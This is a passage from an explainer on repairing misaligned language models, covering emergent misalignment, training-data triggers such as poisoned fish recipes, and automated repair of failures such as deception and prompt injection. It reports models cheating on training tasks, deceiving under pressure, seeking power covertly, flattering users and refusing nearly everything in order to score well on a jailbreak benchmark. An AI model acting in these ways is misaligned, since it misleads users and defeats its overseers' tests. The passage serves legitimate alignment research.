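Repairing the model afterwards worked far better than mixing. The 0.41 per cent rate is about ten answers out of 2,400 (100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three training runs). The unmodified GPT-4o gave none, so the repair was almost complete. In a mix, training continues to reinforce insecure code in coding contexts, and the chat examples don't counteract this there.

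The trigger can also be an everyday topic, such as fishing. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

They repaired their models only with general chat and instruction data, so the experiment doesn't show whether secure code would have removed the rest of the fault. OpenAI's result suggests it might have, since secure code was better at reversing the original habit. A developer who knows what caused a fault therefore has good reason to include correct examples from the same context. Without knowing the cause, a developer will struggle to guess which trigger to include in the repair data or the test.

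*Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed early on that safety training can leave a conditional behaviour in place. Its researchers had planted the behaviour deliberately, but later researchers have seen the same pattern arise by accident. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to cheat on their training tasks and became misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of the original effect remained in tests where the models worked as agents.

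That is a much larger remainder than the ten answers from GPT-4o, and it came from a more realistic training process. The harmful training, the repair and the tests all differed between the two experiments, so any of them may explain the gap. Both experiments still support testing a repaired model on the kind of work that produced the fault.

### Is emergent misalignment unusually easy to reverse?

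The success against emergent misalignment may not extend to other faults. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only two of 12 open models developed emergent misalignment consistently. Models usually mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early avoided the fault in most cases while keeping over 90 per cent of task performance. A habit that appears so late in fine-tuning may have changed little else in the model, which could make it easier to repair than other faults.

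*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment that alternated harmful and good training on Qwen2.5-14B. Misalignment rose sharply after the first harmful round and fell again within 40 good examples. The paper suggests that both the misalignment and its repair may be brittle effects of the form of the data rather than deep changes in the model, which would make the speed of the repair less impressive.

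Sycophancy in a downloaded chat model, by contrast, came from the developer's own training, on far more data, and the model may need some of the same mechanisms to follow reasonable instructions. 120 examples are therefore unlikely to remove it. Wang and colleagues similarly limit their claim to the type of misalignment they studied.

### Ten failures and an automated repairer

The widest test of repairs so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study by Anthropic and its fellows programme. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to repair ten failures, with five agents working in parallel on each for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one processor, received a score and tried again. The models had roughly two to seven billion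 weights. A monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or answers from a stronger model.

For every failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. It had to measure the same mechanism with different material.

| Failure | Behaviour to remove | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | Pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | A new kind of disguise |
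| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data | Tasks with tools |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert grabs for advantage | New text-adventure games |
| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims the source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | Scenes with new occupations |
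| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | Cases under European data law |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the real goal | Games that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

The agents could see their scores on three to five other benchmarks per failure. Each score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the repair had closed:

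$$\text{closed}=\frac{s_{\text{repaired}}-s_{\text{unrepaired}}}{1-s_{\text{unrepaired}}}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark closes half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the shares closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which gives uneven repairs a lower score than an ordinary average would. Closing 90, 40 and 10 per cent of three gaps gives 33 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 47. A repair that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero.

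According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap on the benchmarks the agents could see. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the unrepaired model on the hidden benchmark. The methods still worked when Chen and colleagues applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Each larger model needed its own training, so this result applies to the methods and not to the trained repairs themselves.

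The most demanding test was a Petri audit, in which another model plays the user. Chen and colleagues had used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, but they did not use Petri scores to make any choices. The repaired models did better than the unrepaired ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

The improvement varied by failure. Petri's judge gives a score from 1, the safest, to 10. Repair lowered the prompt injection score from 8.7 to 2.1, 86 per cent of the way to 1. The deception score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, 28 per cent of the way, although the best method had closed 82 per cent of the gap on the visible deception benchmarks. The judge scores the worst moment in a conversation, so Petri is a stricter test and the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, anyone who saw only the benchmark result would have expected a much more honest model.

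Anthropic also tried the approach on a large commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its usual alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65 per cent of the gap on Petri, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But the experiment used Petri both to guide the search and to grade the result, so Petri wasn't a held-out test.

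### What the ten repairs cost

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) or the ability to follow precise instructions (IFEval). MMLU scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten chosen methods, and GSM8K scores for seven. The largest drop on GSM8K was ten points, after the repair for reward hacking.

Instruction-following declined more, with IFEval scores falling after all ten repairs and by 9.5 to 12 points after five of them. These five still passed the check because, with 200 prompts, it detects only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that an ability is unchanged.

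Any one of these losses could be due to chance. If the repairs had no effect, ten independent losses in a row would happen only about once in 1,000 tries. The ten repairs weren't independent, because they shared five base models and one set of prompts, but a real loss is still the most likely explanation. A firm whose product depends on exact formats should test for it separately.

### Why the comparison with human researchers isn't direct

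Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures. For all seven, the best automated method closed more of the gap than the best human idea.

Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents received a score after every attempt, while the humans couldn't test an idea and improve it. The automated result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it is partly luck. Chen and colleagues add that their participants may not represent the strongest researchers, who might have more time and better incentives.

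On deception, the average human idea closed 20 per cent of the gap, while the best method from each automated search closed 85 per cent on average across several runs. But according to Anthropic, the best automated method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Anthropic sees the results as support for having agents find promising methods and people refine them.

### Sycophancy on new subjects and over several turns

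In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to train sycophancy away. They took public language tasks, added a user's opinion and trained the model to answer correctly regardless of that opinion. They measured sycophancy with political opinions and incorrect sums, which the models accepted if the user did. The repair data and the tests therefore covered different subjects.

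Of the methods Anthropic's agents proposed for sycophancy, 98 per cent also trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Qwen3.5-2B repaired with the top method beat the unrepaired version on the hidden benchmark, in which a user keeps pressing the model over several turns. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but Petri's longest conversations had only five turns, so it doesn't show whether the repair would last through an hour of friendly chat.

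Chen and colleagues also repeated the search with restrictions on the kind of training, and the results show how unevenly a sycophancy repair can spread. One benchmark measures whether the model's feedback on a text changes with the user's opinion of it. Another uses personal disputes from a Reddit forum, in which a sycophantic model takes the user's side. The table shows the share of the gap closed.

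| Permitted training | Feedback | Personal disputes | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on public data | 41.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| SFT on any permitted data | 37.0% | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| SFT plus matching a frozen copy | 61.9% | 12.9% | 18.7% |
| Any method | 67.7% | 33.3% | 26.4% |

Ordinary SFT produced a large improvement in feedback but almost none in personal disputes, so a team that tested only feedback would have thought the repair had worked. Results improved when the agents could also train the model to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. The best method steered that copy away from sycophancy and trained the model to match it, so the finished model needed no steering in use.

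The combined score also includes a third benchmark, which tests factual answers when the user has stated a belief and is the closest of the three to the Canberra fault. If the score combines only these three, the published figures imply that even the best method closed less than 10 per cent of the gap on the third. Giving in on facts was apparently harder to repair than flattery about a user's writing, at least in a model with two billion weights. Each row comes from a single search, so the smaller differences could be chance.

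In a further search, the agents could train only methods that a judge model rated as surprising. The winner did better than the ordinary search's winner on the visible sycophancy benchmarks, but worse under Petri, where it was barely safer than the unrepaired model. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports that another automated agent reduced failures in sycophancy and political bias, but the evaluations targeted the faults under repair.

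### Which repairs generalised and which stayed narrow

The clearest difference is in how many tests guided the repair. In one search for a repair against prompt injection, Chen and colleagues used a single visible benchmark. The winning repair closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0 per cent on a second and −11.9 per cent on a third, where it did worse than the unrepaired model.

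They repeated this for jailbreaks with three teams, each of which saw a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but on average none improved on the benchmarks it hadn't seen. Some methods succeeded by refusing nearly everything. On one benchmark, methods that refused too many harmless requests closed 95.2 per cent of the gap, while acceptable methods closed 43.1 per cent. In the worst case, the share of harmless requests the model answered fell to 0.06, against a required minimum of 0.58.

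More effort on the same tests brought little further improvement. Chen and colleagues ran Petri on repair methods for deception and prompt injection, taken from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking. For deception, the top method scored 5.7, no better than a mid-ranked method's 5.4. For prompt injection, the top method scored 2.1 and the mid-ranked one 2.5. The evidence is tentative, with only four methods per failure, but it suggests that someone who already has a decent repair should spend the remaining time on new kinds of test.

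The examples can also force a repair to be more general. The best method for deception trained the model on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The model had to correct a false statement, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and continue, but accept the true version. A model can't learn this by contradicting everything, as it could from false statements alone. The method also included examples that rewarded following harmless formatting instructions, yet deception was among the five failures with the largest losses on IFEval.

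Training on the model's own answers may help, but it isn't enough. About 74 per cent of the methods in the study did this, including successful ones. But in the restricted sycophancy search, SFT that could use such answers did no better than SFT on public data. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that training a model to be consistent with itself can strengthen its existing faults.

Dubiński and colleagues offer some separate evidence from inoculation prompting, a preventive method. Developers add a system prompt to the bad training examples that excuses the behaviour, so that the model is less likely to misbehave without the prompt. However, the prompt can then trigger misbehaviour when it is present. After GPT-4.1 was trained this way on wrong trivia answers, the same prompt led to misaligned answers 21.6 per cent of the time if another model had written the examples, and 11.6 per cent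 if GPT-4.1 had written them. Using examples written by the model itself also reduced misaligned answers in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B.

### Does a repair survive later training?

A repair can weaken when a firm fine-tunes the model again on its own documents or customer conversations. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier findings that as few as ten examples can compromise a model's safety training and that even harmless datasets can weaken it. Wang and colleagues saw a related effect in a version of GPT-4o without safety training. The model sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted, and it did so more often after fine-tuning on harmless text written by people.

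One explanation treats a trained model as elastic, so that later changes tend to pull it back towards its original behaviour. In this account, the pull of a dataset $D_i$ is

$$F_i\propto|D_i|\;\Delta D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{D_i})$$

where $|D_i|$ is its size and the second factor is the change in how far the model's predictions are from that data. For the same change, ten million original examples pull 1,000 times as hard as 10,000 repair examples. The paper adds the hypothesis that some later examples do more harm than others, namely those that produce large gradients because the model's current behaviour fits them badly.

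If the account is right, it would help explain why emergent misalignment is so easy to reverse. The bad examples are few and recent, and the much larger body of earlier training pulls the model back towards good behaviour. A repair to a downloaded model is also a small, recent addition, so it could be undone in the same way. It's less clear which way sycophancy would move. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning increases it, so a drift towards the model's state before that tuning wouldn't necessarily bring it back.

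Direct tests give mixed results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, the realigned Qwen model stayed aligned even after another round of harmful training. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that the outcome of a repair depended on the method used for the harmful training. Realignment worked about equally well after LoRA, two of its variants or ORPO, which trains on preferred and rejected answers. After DPO or IA3, which only rescales some internal values, realignment occasionally made the model less safe, for reasons that are still unknown.

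Those experiments alternate harmful and corrective training, which most firms won't do. The more relevant test would be to repair sycophancy, fine-tune the model on ordinary business data and then measure sycophancy again on held-out conversations. Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't test whether their repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The evidence from unlearning isn't reassuring, since suppressed information can return after quantisation or, as in LACUNA, after a little unrelated training.

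A firm that plans its own fine-tuning can avoid some of the risk by doing it before the repair. If the firm later trains the model on new data, it should rerun the held-out tests after each round, including prompts from the context in which the fault first appeared.
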